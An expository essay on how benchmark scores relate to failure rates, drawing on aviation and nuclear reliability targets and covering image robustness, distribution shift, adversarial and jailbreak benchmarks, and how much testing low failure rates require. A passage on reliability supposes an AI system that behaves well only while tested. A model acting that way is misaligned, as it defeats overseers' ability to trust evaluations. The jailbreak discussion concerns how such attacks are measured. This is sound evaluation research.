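# Robustness benchmarks and the reliability that catastrophic risk requires

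## How accuracy scores and failure rates differ

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs differ from those it learned from. These inputs might be blurred photographs, unfamiliar phrases or sentences written to trick it. Researchers mostly measure robustness with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test inputs with a scoring rule. The result is one average score, such as 94% of questions answered correctly. Engineers who design flight controls or reactor shutdown systems instead use the failure rate, which is the probability of failure per unit of use, such as an hour, a mile or a single action. Some of their targets are as low as one failure in a billion hours.

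Developers now let AI models take actions as well as give answers, and a small share of those actions could do irreversible harm. Benchmark scores are plentiful, but a regulator worried about catastrophes would want failure rates. Deriving those rates from the scores is harder than it looks, and much of the difficulty comes from how the two measures are defined.

### From an average score to a failure rate

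A benchmark score is the fraction of test inputs on which the model's output passes. Because every input counts equally, the score measures average-case performance, and rare failures barely change it. A failure that occurs on one input in 10,000 lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points, and a test set of 1,000 randomly chosen inputs has about a 90% chance of containing no such input.

A failure rate needs different weights, because what matters is how often each input turns up in real use. Engineers call that distribution of inputs and conditions the operational profile. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes out the simplest case, a system that acts only when something calls on it:

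probability of failure on demand = Σ P(x) × F(x)

The sum runs over every possible demand x. P(x) is the chance that the next demand is x, and F(x) is 1 if the system fails dangerously on x and 0 if it does not.

Change P and the failure rate changes, though nobody has touched the system. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. As a rough calculation, a user whose work resembles the easier set nine times in ten would see about 87% correct answers, and a user with the opposite mix about 59%. Neither number is *the* reliability of GPT-4o. Hence Zhao's main claim, that a statement about reliability has to name the users and the conditions of use. (The task mixes in that evaluation were themselves illustrative. Nobody had measured what real users ask.)

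The same question can be asked in many ways. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing the format of prompts, but not their meaning, shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, by up to 76 percentage points. A benchmark with one phrasing per question does not measure this variation. The experiment does not show how much the variation matters in practice, because that depends on which formats people use.

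A judge, which can be a person, a rule or a model, must also decide whether F(x) is 0 or 1. Software engineers call this judge an "oracle". Judging a language model's output is often difficult because human raters disagree and overlook errors, and models that grade other models tend to favour longer answers and their own. A judge that wrongly fails one good output in 1,000 barely changes the score on an ordinary benchmark. But if the true failure rate is one in a million, the same judge reports about a thousand false failures for every real one.

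Then there is exposure, the amount of use: how many actions a system takes, or how many hours it runs. Suppose that each use fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one use goes well is 1 − p, the chance that all n uses go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, and so the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Engineers often give success rates in nines, so three nines is 99.9% and five nines is 99.999%. A model with three nines would score very well on most benchmarks, but it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 uses, and at a million uses a day it fails about a thousand times daily. Five nines lowers the chance of a failure in 1,000 uses to 1%, but a million daily uses still produce about ten failures. That would be acceptable if each failure were a clumsy email, but not if each one deleted a hospital database.

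The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is often untrue in real use because requests share users, documents and servers. When failures cluster, the chance of seeing none can be higher than the formula gives, and the worst days have more failures than they would under independence.

### Where the demanding targets come from

The best-known target in safety engineering is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion, for each way an airliner's systems could cause a catastrophe. It came from rough estimates, which the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes in an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024). In the 1960s, while working out requirements for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, the British Civil Aviation Authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a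 ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-caused catastrophes together.

A joint ceiling is awkward to enforce because checking whether an aircraft meets it requires analysing every system on board. So the authority assumed at most a hundred such catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share of the 10⁻⁷ ceiling, which is 10⁻⁹. *System Design and Analysis*, an older European text from the Joint Aviation Authorities, says the figure of one hundred was assumed "arbitrarily".

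The FAA requires worse failures to be rarer. It accepts a "major" failure condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, at around 10⁻⁵ per hour or less, and a "hazardous" one, which might kill a few people, at 10⁻⁷ or less. Only a "catastrophic" one, which normally means the loss of the aircraft, must be as rare as 10⁻⁹.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That corresponds to roughly 10⁸ flight hours, or some nine hours a day for each aircraft. If each of a hundred catastrophic failure conditions occurred at exactly that rate, the same fleet could expect about ten catastrophes, which would be unacceptable. The FAA does not treat the figure as an accident-rate goal, and meeting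 it is not enough for approval if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The agency also generally requires that no single failure, however improbable, cause a catastrophe. As Littlewood and Strigini note, the figure excludes software faults.

Other industries use a general standard, IEC 61508, which covers electronic and programmable safety systems. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels and gives each level two ranges, one for functions that act only on rare demand and one for functions that act continuously or often (more than once a year). Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce the ranges:

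| Safety integrity level | Rare demand: probability of failure per demand | Frequent or continuous use: probability of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two columns are not interchangeable. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has a software-based protection system that steps in when the reactor gets into a dangerous state. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives its requirement as 10⁻³ per demand. This is less lax than it looks beside 10⁻⁹, because a failure does harm only when the reactor needs the system. If the reactor needed it once a year (an invented figure), the system would fail in an emergency about once in a thousand years, or roughly 10⁻⁷ per hour.

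A language model that scores 99.9% on a benchmark has as many nines as the Sizewell B target, but the comparison is meaningful only if the benchmark's inputs resemble the demands the model will face and the judge counts the failures that matter.

Choosing the unit also takes judgement. Littlewood and Strigini note that flight-control failures are most likely during take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. They also mention an air traffic control computer that is allowed at most three seconds of downtime a year, and an urban train processor whose failure rate must be below 10⁻¹² per hour.

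### A worked example: one catastrophe per century

The same arithmetic works for an AI system. As a hypothetical example, suppose a widely used system takes 10⁹ actions a year and society will tolerate one catastrophe from it per century. The system takes 10¹¹ actions in a century, so its failure rate must be no higher than 10⁻¹¹ per action, or eleven nines of reliability.

Even at this rate, the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in the hundred years (p = 10⁻¹¹, n = 10¹¹), and about 1% in any single year. If use grows tenfold, the tolerable rate per action falls to 10⁻¹², even though the system is no worse than before.

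Nobody could hope to confirm 10⁻¹¹ by running the system and counting catastrophes. It helps to split the rate into three probabilities and multiply them:

- the chance that an action offers an opportunity for catastrophe at all, say 10⁻⁴ (most actions are things like formatting a table);
- the chance that the system fails, given such an opportunity, say another 10⁻⁴;
- the chance that nothing catches the failure in time, given that it has happened, say 10⁻³.

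The product of the three rates is 10⁻¹¹. Each year, the system meets 100,000 dangerous opportunities and fails in ten of them, and safeguards miss one failure in a thousand, which leaves one uncaught catastrophe per century on average. Each of the three rates is close to what ordinary methods can measure, and each can be lowered in a different way. Removing dangerous permissions reduces the opportunities, improving the model reduces the failures, and adding checks reduces the share of failures that go uncaught.

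Each probability in the product has to hold under the conditions that the earlier ones describe. Suppose a monitor misses one failure in 1,000 across all kinds of failure but one in ten of the kind that leads to catastrophe. The third factor should then be 10⁻¹ rather than the average 10⁻³, which raises the total a hundredfold to 10⁻⁹ and shortens the expected wait for a catastrophe from a century to a year. The model's own failure probability has the same problem. A benchmark of everyday tasks gives a failure probability for everyday tasks, but the middle factor concerns the one action in 10,000 where the stakes are high, and those situations may well be stranger and harder than the rest.

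### Finding faults and estimating how often they strike

Test inputs can serve two purposes. In what Zhao calls debug testing, the tester looks for faults to remove, and so deliberately picks hard or suspicious cases. In acceptance testing, the tester treats the system as if it were already in service, draws cases that represent real use, and asks whether the results support a claim about future failures. Zhao compares debug testing to a driving instructor making a pupil repeat difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to an examiner following a set protocol to decide whether the pupil may drive alone.

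A system can have many faults and still rarely fail, so a team could fix bugs for months and hardly change what users experience. Zhao and Littlewood both draw on a 1984 study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults were so obscure that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. In Littlewood's reproduction of the data, the most frequent faults, which each cause a failure about every nineteen months, made up at most 1.1% of the faults in any product. Zhao calculates, for a simple case, that removing a hundred "5,000-year" faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single "five-year" fault lowers it by 0.2.

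Rare faults can still matter when exposure is large. A fault that occurs about once every 5,000 years is negligible on one machine, but across a million machines it occurs some 200 times a year. The team was right to ignore it if each failure is only a nuisance, but they should have fixed it first if a single failure would be a catastrophe.

Zhao argues that most of the challenging AI benchmarks are closer to debug testing, because their makers choose difficult tasks to expose weaknesses. A system can score 60% on such a set and still be reliable in daily use, or score 99% and be unreliable if the set omits its users' real tasks. Benchmarks can still contribute to an acceptance claim if somebody justifies the link between the test inputs and the operational profile. Statistical reweighting can sometimes supply that link, but it cannot make up for untested situations.

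Zhao uses an invented customer-support model to show what an acceptance claim would contain. The claim specifies the customers, the version of the service, the unit (one conversation about a billing dispute), the severity of failure that counts, and a threshold. Testers must show with 95% confidence that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of conversations. Suppose the tests yield an estimate of 1.8%, with an upper confidence bound of 2.9%. The operator should still not accept the system, because the true rate could plausibly be above 2.5%. A new model version, a different customer base or a changed judge can also undermine the claim. A leaderboard score includes none of these details, so it is useful for comparing models but not enough for deciding whether to rely on one.

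### Reliability, safety and security

In Zhao's usage, reliability concerns whether a system keeps providing the service it should under stated conditions. Safety concerns freedom from intolerable harm, and security concerns protection against threats, including deliberate attacks. A system can be unreliable but safe, like a chatbot that often misformats dates, or reliable by most standards but dangerous, like an agent that completes 99.99% of its tasks and wipes a production server when it fails. A security breach can both disrupt the service and cause harm.

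A low average failure rate alone establishes neither safety nor security. Judging safety also requires working out which failures cause harm, how much harm they cause, and what safeguards could prevent it. For security, the calculation itself fails, because P(x) describes how often ordinary use produces an input, while an attacker who finds a failing input will send it repeatedly, however rare it was before. Zhao therefore excludes adaptive attackers from the reliability framework. Zhao also sets AI agents aside as needing further modelling, because an agent's early actions change the conditions its later actions meet.

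How far this framework applies is disputed. Zhao argues that a language model is still software, so the concepts of reliability engineering still apply and only the modelling gets harder. There is a similar, long-running dispute about conventional programs. Littlewood holds that software failures call for probabilities even though a given bug always fails on the same input, because nobody knows when that input will next arrive. Daniels and Tudor object that software has no steady failure rate to estimate. In their example, a program with a counter works 65,535 times in a row and fails on the next run. This seems to be an argument against assuming a constant rate more than against using probability, since an engineer who doesn't know about the counter is still uncertain when the program will fail. But those who think catastrophic AI failures are of a different kind can make a stronger objection.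 An attacker searches for the failing input, and a system pursuing its own aims might behave well for as long as anyone is testing it, so a long record without failures would be weak evidence about its next action.

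## What robustness benchmarks measure

All robustness benchmarks measure how often a model fails on inputs harder than those in an ordinary test. Depending on the benchmark, these are damaged copies of ordinary inputs, inputs from a new place or an under-represented group of people, or inputs made by an attacker. Each benchmark also has its own scoring rule, and a few of these rules make it awkward to work out the number of failures from the score.

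### Damaged images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which is built from the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each picture is damaged in 15 ways, such as sensor noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each. A model that has not trained on the damaged pictures must name the object in every one.

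Let E(s, c) be the model's error rate on corruption type c at severity s, and let A(s, c) be the error rate of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on the same pictures. The corruption error for type c is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruption types, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others. For example, fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does.

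ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, misclassified 239 of every thousand clean pictures and had an mCE of 76.7. The mCE is relative to AlexNet's errors, so it only sets limits on how many damaged pictures ResNet-50 got wrong. AlexNet presumably misclassified at least 435 of every thousand damaged pictures, its figure for clean ones, and at most all of them, so ResNet-50 misclassified between 334 and 767. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative score, which measures how much a model's errors rise when the pictures are damaged. On that score ResNet-50 was slightly worse than AlexNet, at 105 against 100, so although it was better at recognising objects in general, it was no better at coping with damage.

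*DINOv3* (2025), on a large vision model from Meta, claims the best ImageNet-C robustness of the models it compares. Results published as plain accuracy are easier to convert to failures per thousand. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), the best of the compared methods classifies 26.3% of ImageNet-C images correctly, which is 737 failures per thousand. That is six fewer than CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text. On CIFAR-10-C, a version with small images and ten classes, *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports 130 failures per thousand, the lowest in its own comparison. These figures can't be used to rank the methods across papers because the models, classes and training all differ.

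### New hospitals and minority groups

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *WILDS* that a model can withstand artificial damage to its inputs and still perform poorly under the shifts that occur in real use. They collected ten datasets with such shifts. In one of them, Camelyon17, the model looks for tumours in slides of lymph-node tissue, and the test slides come from a hospital that supplied no training data. A standard model made 68 errors per thousand on slides from the training hospitals and 297 per thousand on slides from the new one.

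In CivilComments, a model classifies online comments as toxic or harmless. The benchmark measures accuracy separately on the toxic and harmless comments that mention each of eight identities (female, Muslim, Black and so on), and the score is the lowest of these accuracies. The standard model made 78 errors per thousand comments on average, but 440 per thousand in its worst group. Group DRO, a training method that concentrates on whichever group is doing worst, reduced the worst-group figure to 300.

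Medical images are still hard for newer models. *Does DINOv3 Set a New Medical Vision Standard?* (2025) found that DINOv3 did much worse on pathology slides than models built for pathology. The paper's tests include tumour detection on Camelyon17 slides from outside the training domain.

Some WILDS scores, such as the correlation used for estimating wealth from satellite images, cannot be converted into failures. Koh and colleagues also selected datasets where the shift greatly reduced performance, and left out real shifts that made little difference. The rise in failures from 68 to 297 is therefore a poor guide to how much worse a typical model would do at a typical new hospital.

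### Changes chosen by an attacker

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change to the image. Its best-known ranking uses the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and lets an attacker shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, a change people barely notice.

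Nobody can check every allowed change on a large network, so Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack, a set of four attack programs that run one after another. Each program works only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and whatever survives all four counts as robust. A cleverer attack might break more, so the score is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. (Mathematical certificates give a lower bound, often a very pessimistic one.)

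The best model on the 2021 leaderboard made 78 errors per thousand clean images and 334 under attack. By 2023 the leading entry made 289 under attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a later network by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place, so the leader's figure is now at most 289. Models without special training do far worse. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack pushed nearly all of them below 10% accuracy, or more than 900 errors per thousand.

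The allowed changes are a convention, which critics have called both too permissive and too narrow. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the 8-step limit is unrealistically generous to the attacker, because even simple detectors spot the altered images almost every time. But real attackers need not stick to one kind of change. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that the failure rate, averaged over ten models, is 23.5 percentage points higher when the worst case covers several kinds of change instead of one.

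### Requests a model should refuse

Robustness benchmarks for language models usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to give a harmful answer. *HarmBench* (2024) standardised this measurement by supplying a list of harmful behaviours (from cybercrime to chemical weapons), programs that disguise the requests, and a trained classifier that judges the answers. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports that the classifier agrees with human judgements about as well as GPT-4 does.

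The first HarmBench evaluation covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. Each attack has its own success rate against a given model. A hypothetical model might give harmful answers to 20 of 1,000 requests under one attack and 600 under another. A "best" refusal score therefore means little unless it is reported with the attack used, the number of attempts allowed, and the judge that decided which answers were harmful.

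A jailbreak's measured success rate depends heavily on how the answers are judged. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, note that papers on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, often claim success rates close to 100%. Human raters gave much lower scores, because jailbreaks that defeat the safety training also tend to make the model less capable, and the answers are often useless. The StrongREJECT evaluator therefore grades how much useful information an answer gives. Its grades agree better with human judgement, but they are harder to convert into a number of failures. An average of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 could mean 200 fully useful answers in a thousand or a thousand slightly useful ones, and those are very different outcomes if the answers are instructions for making a nerve agent.

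### What limits the resolution of a score

The size of the test set is the first limit on a benchmark's precision. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the smallest possible change in score is 0.1 failures per thousand. Sampling error is much larger, with a 95% range of about nine failures per thousand in either direction at 71% accuracy. Small changes in procedure also affect scores. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, using a quarter of the images and leaving out one of the four attacks raised scores by about 0.5 points over the leaderboard's, which means missing about five failures per thousand. These differences matter little when two models are ten points apart. ImageNet-C has 75 corrupted versions of every image, but 75 versions of one photograph give a tester much less information than 75 different photographs would.

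Wrong labels have the same effect as a judge that sometimes fails good outputs. Suppose annotators mislabelled a fraction e of the test inputs, and suppose the model never repeats their mistakes. If its true failure rate is p, the benchmark reports

e + (1 − e) × p

However reliable the model becomes, the reported rate never drops below e. Running the test again doesn't help, because the same labels are wrong each time. People can recheck the apparent failures by hand, which is quick when there are few. That removes false alarms but misses cases where the model and the annotator made the same mistake, and a model that learned from similar annotators may well repeat their mistakes.

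Some inputs have no usable right answer, so a person would fail on them too. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the ImageNet-C pictures for other tests, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object completely.

Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a model may refuse a request one time and answer it the next. If a model refuses a request 99 times in 100, a benchmark that samples one output per request will usually record a pass. Repeated sampling is needed to estimate how often the model answers. RobustBench avoids this problem by excluding randomised classifiers, for which even the definition of robust accuracy changes.

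Benchmark scores also depend on the choice of conditions. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average performance over corruptions, weighted by roughly how often they occur in the world. Their benchmark, however, weights all 15 types and all five severities equally, though a real camera is unlikely to meet frost, pixelation and frosted glass equally often. The severity levels are also arbitrary. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, CLIP misclassifies 84.2% of glass-blurred images, while in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), glass blur reduces a CLIP model's accuracy by only 9.4%. The models may differ, but most of the discrepancy probably comes from how strongly each team blurred the images. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) partly addresses these problems with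 a tool that selects the corruptions and their settings separately for each field of use.

Finally, most scores weight all errors equally. A classifier is penalised as much for confusing two breeds of terrier as for mistaking a lorry for a road sign. The wildlife dataset in WILDS is an exception. Koh and colleagues chose a score that gives rare species extra weight because ecologists most need to count endangered animals correctly. A benchmark could also weight errors by harm, but someone would have to decide how harmful each error is.

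### What worst-group and worst-case scores add

The most obvious fault of an average is that it can hide a high error rate for one group, and a worst-group score corrects this. The CivilComments model made 78 errors per thousand overall but 440 per thousand for one group.

Worst-group accuracy helps only with groups that someone has defined. If a model fails on sarcasm or dialect, no group score will show it unless that is one of the groups. Each group's score is still an average, and smaller groups give noisier averages. In the WILDS experiments, average accuracy on CivilComments varied by 0.1 points between training runs, while worst-group accuracy varied by 3.6 points. To estimate the overall failure rate on real comments, a tester would also need to know what share of them falls into each group.

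Robust accuracy takes the worst case near each test image and averages over images. It is easy to misread as a measure of the failure rate in ordinary use, which it can overstate or understate. If a model makes 334 errors per thousand under attack, about a third of the test images have a nearby version that it gets wrong. The score does not measure how often such versions would turn up without an attacker, which could be once in ten pictures or once in a billion. It also does not cover images far from the test images, so a model could have excellent robust accuracy and still fail on every photograph taken in heavy snow.

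### What the scores are good for

Benchmark developers mostly claim to rank models, which is more modest than claiming to measure a failure rate. Hendrycks and Dietterich, for instance, say that ImageNet-C shows which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications. The benchmarks rank models well. Dividing a model's errors by AlexNet's doesn't help count failures, but it is a sensible way to compare two models across corruptions of unequal difficulty.

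A shared test also corrects overly optimistic claims. Croce and colleagues counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, with no clear way to tell which defences worked. When they ran AutoAttack on published models, almost all were less robust than originally reported. Koh and colleagues tried three training methods designed to handle distribution shifts and found that, apart from gains on CivilComments, they generally did no better than ordinary training. RobustBench lists clean accuracy beside robust accuracy, and *VanillaBench* (2026) uses those records to calculate how much clean accuracy is lost in robust models.

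A fixed test set is handy for catching regressions as well. A developer who runs it before and after an update can see quickly if something broke, even when the score says little about absolute risk. And a very bad score is informative by itself: nobody needs an operational profile to distrust a model that fails on 900 images in a thousand. (Whether a better average also means fewer rare failures is a harder question, which depends on how the improvement came about.)

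*VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tests models that take both pictures and text, ranks them by mCE and judges deployment risk by the largest drop in accuracy and the rate of severe failures. The ranking depends on the set of questions. Qwen3-VL-30B led on one set with 62.9% of the reference model's errors, and InternVL3.5-14B led on another with 85.0%.

### From a robustness score to a failure rate

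The simplest conversion weights the score for each condition by how often that condition occurs, as in the earlier GPT-4o example. On ImageNet-C, CLIP fails on 450 of every thousand pictures with changed brightness, 630 of every thousand with fog and 870 of every thousand with Gaussian noise, which is typical of low light. Suppose 80% of one camera's damaged pictures have changed brightness and 20% have fog. CLIP would fail on 486 of every thousand. If a night camera's damaged pictures were 80% noise and 20% fog, CLIP would fail on 822 of every thousand. The benchmark weights all its conditions equally, which gives 743 for both cameras.

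This still leaves out everything between and beyond the benchmark's conditions. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to cover the whole input space. They want the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong, and they estimate it in four steps:

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, each so small that all inputs in it should have the same correct label.
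2. Estimate the probability that the next input falls in each cell, by smoothing over a sample of operational data.
3. Draw random inputs inside each cell and count how often the model gets them wrong.
4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the products.

In symbols, with Op(i) for the probability of cell i and λ(i) for the model's failure probability inside it, the failure rate is

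λ = Σ Op(i) × λ(i)

This is the earlier sum for the probability of failure on demand, with a local failure probability instead of a 0 or 1 for each input. λ(i) reflects local robustness, and Op(i) reflects the operational profile. Dong and colleagues also combine the uncertainties of all the estimates into an upper confidence bound.

They tried the method first on invented data, in which every input is a point in a square. Two of the datasets used 62,500 cells and the dense one 250,000. Their results, converted into failures per thousand, were:

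| Dataset | Ordinary test error | Cells weighted equally | Cells weighted by operational profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 18.0 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Sparse data | 80.0 | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| Dense data | 7.9 | 4.7 | 5.2 |

In the running example, real inputs cluster near the boundary between the two classes, where the model makes most of its mistakes. Weighting by use therefore raises the estimate from 3.0 to 4.9.

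The gap between the first and last columns is more troubling. If the test points come from the operational profile, the ordinary test error estimates the same quantity as the last column, yet for the sparse data the test error is almost ten times higher. Dong and colleagues take the low cell averages as a sign that the models are robust. Small test sets might explain part of the gap. The way the method labels cells that contain no data might also contribute. It treats the model's own majority vote in such a cell as the correct answer, so if the model is wrong throughout the cell, the measured error there is zero.

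The confidence bounds also need care. For the running example, Dong and colleagues report an upper bound of 4.899 per thousand, barely above the estimate. Their formula gives that number only if the column they label as variance holds standard deviations. If it holds variances, the bound is about 8.8 per thousand.

The method makes seven assumptions:

- Inputs with different correct labels keep a minimum distance from each other, and the existing data reveal that distance.
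- The dataset is a fair sample of real use.
- Every input in a small enough cell has the same label.
- In every cell, the model does better than random guessing.
- Inputs are spread evenly within a cell.
- The estimates for different cells are independent of each other.
- When testers can check only some of the cells, the choice of cells is the main source of uncertainty.

Dong and colleagues admit that several of these are hard to justify. For instance, developers often collect equal numbers of examples from each class, but classes don't occur equally often in real use. For catastrophic failures, the fourth assumption seems the weakest, since a safety engineer would be looking for regions where the model is confidently and consistently wrong.

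Photographs are harder to assess this way because dividing each colour value into ten intervals gives even a 32-by-32-pixel picture 10³⁰⁷² cells. Dong and colleagues therefore compress the pictures into 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the operational profile in that compressed form, and test a random selection of regions around pictures they already have. Testing each CIFAR-10 region took nearly seven seconds. The computing time is manageable, but the method no longer tests regions without data, so unfamiliar situations add nothing to the estimated failure rate.

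On CIFAR-10, adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the model) almost doubled the ordinary test error, from 8.5% to 16.3%, while the estimated failure rate fell. The two measures therefore favor different models. Which measure to trust depends largely on whether real images vary the way the random changes inside a cell do.

The vehicle case studies show the same trade-off. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure rate of a simulated underwater robot that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. But for a real ground vehicle that reads five kinds of traffic sign, it cut the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

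The underwater study also links misclassification to accidents. Dong and colleagues drew a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure, in which a misread object can lead the robot too close to a pipeline or a wind-farm cable. Working down the tree from a tolerable accident rate would give the highest tolerable misclassification rate. They propose basing the tolerable accident rate on the record of human divers and remote operators, but say the data may be lacking and urge manufacturers and operators to start collecting it.

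## How much testing a low failure rate needs

Suppose a model gets through a long test without a serious failure. Its measured failure rate is zero, but its true rate probably isn't. A few lines of algebra show how high the true rate could still be, provided that the test inputs are independent draws from the operational profile and the judge misses no failures. Both conditions are hard to meet, and even when they hold, showing that a failure rate is very low takes a discouraging amount of testing.

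### The rule of three

With a failure probability of p per use, set the chance of n clean uses in a row to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A system with a failure rate above 3/n has less than a 5% chance of passing n independent tests without a failure, so passing them all gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 (−ln 0.01). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who read about complication rates of zero. After 100 operations without a complication, a surgeon can rule out only risks above 3%, at 95% confidence.

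A flawless score on a 10,000-item benchmark therefore puts an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on the failure rate. A service with a million uses a day could get that score and still fail 300 times a day. In the earlier example of one catastrophe per century, the tolerable rate was 10⁻¹¹ per action, so testers would need 3 × 10¹¹ actions without a catastrophe. At 10⁹ actions a year, that takes 300 years.

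Splitting the rate into three factors helps less than one might hope. To confirm that the safeguards miss at most one failure in 1,000, testers need to see them catch 3,000 out of 3,000, and at the example's ten failures a year that also takes 300 years. The split saves time only if testers can stage realistic failures instead of waiting for them. Then 3,000 staged failures would do for the safeguards, and 30,000 staged opportunities for the model, with its allowance of one failure in 10,000. (Bounding three factors at 95% confidence each guarantees only about 85% confidence that all three bounds hold.)

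A test that allows no failures is also hard for a good system to pass. A system that just meets its target failure rate has a 5% chance of passing. To pass half the time, it would need a failure rate less than a quarter of the target.

The standard IEC 61508 includes the same arithmetic in an annex on software that already has a record of use. The annex is guidance and does not bind anyone. Daniels and Tudor reproduce its table of how much failure-free history each safety integrity level needs:

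| Safety integrity level | Demands, 95% confidence | Demands, 99% confidence | Hours, 95% confidence | Hours, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10² | 4.6 × 10² | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ |
| 2 | 3 × 10³ | 4.6 × 10³ | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
| 4 | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ |

(Their copy has 4.6 × 10⁵ in the top right cell, which must be a slip because it is less than the figure for 95%.) Each entry is 3 or 4.6 divided by the strictest failure rate in the level's range. The demand columns look manageable, but the hours columns do not, since 3 × 10⁹ hours is about 340,000 years for one device, or 34 years for 10,000 identical devices running day and night. Developers of driverless cars face the same problem, measured in miles.

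### Waiting for failures and extrapolating from bug fixes

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), asked whether any statistical method gets round these numbers. They began with life testing, in which engineers run copies of a system under real conditions until some of them fail. If the average time to failure is μ, and the tester runs n copies, replaces any that fail and stops at the r-th failure, the expected duration is μ × r/n. A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour flight has a μ of about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected time to the first failure is then:

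| Copies on test | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁰ | 1,141,550 |
| 10 | 10⁹ | 114,155 |
| 100 | 10⁸ | 11,415 |
| 10,000 | 10⁶ | 114 |

Butler and Finelli add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive equipment. Stopping the test at the first failure also gives very weak evidence. If testers set the pass mark so that they reject a good system only 5% of the time, they accept a system ten times worse more than half the time. Waiting for three failures cuts the chance of accepting the worse system to about 1%, but the test then takes 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

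Reliability growth models seem to reduce the testing needed. Developers test a program, fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the fall in its failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on program A1, one of six from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. Its failure probability per input was 0.98 after one bug removal and 0.00077 after six. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these figures, which implies that each further removal divides the failure rate by about four.

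A flight computer that reads ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in a ten-hour flight, so the required 10⁻⁹ chance of failure per flight means about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. On the fitted line, the 24th bug is the first to cause failures less often than that, so developers must remove the first 23. The 23rd causes a failure about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At a tenth of a second per input, finding it takes about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, finding the last bug that must be removed takes between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

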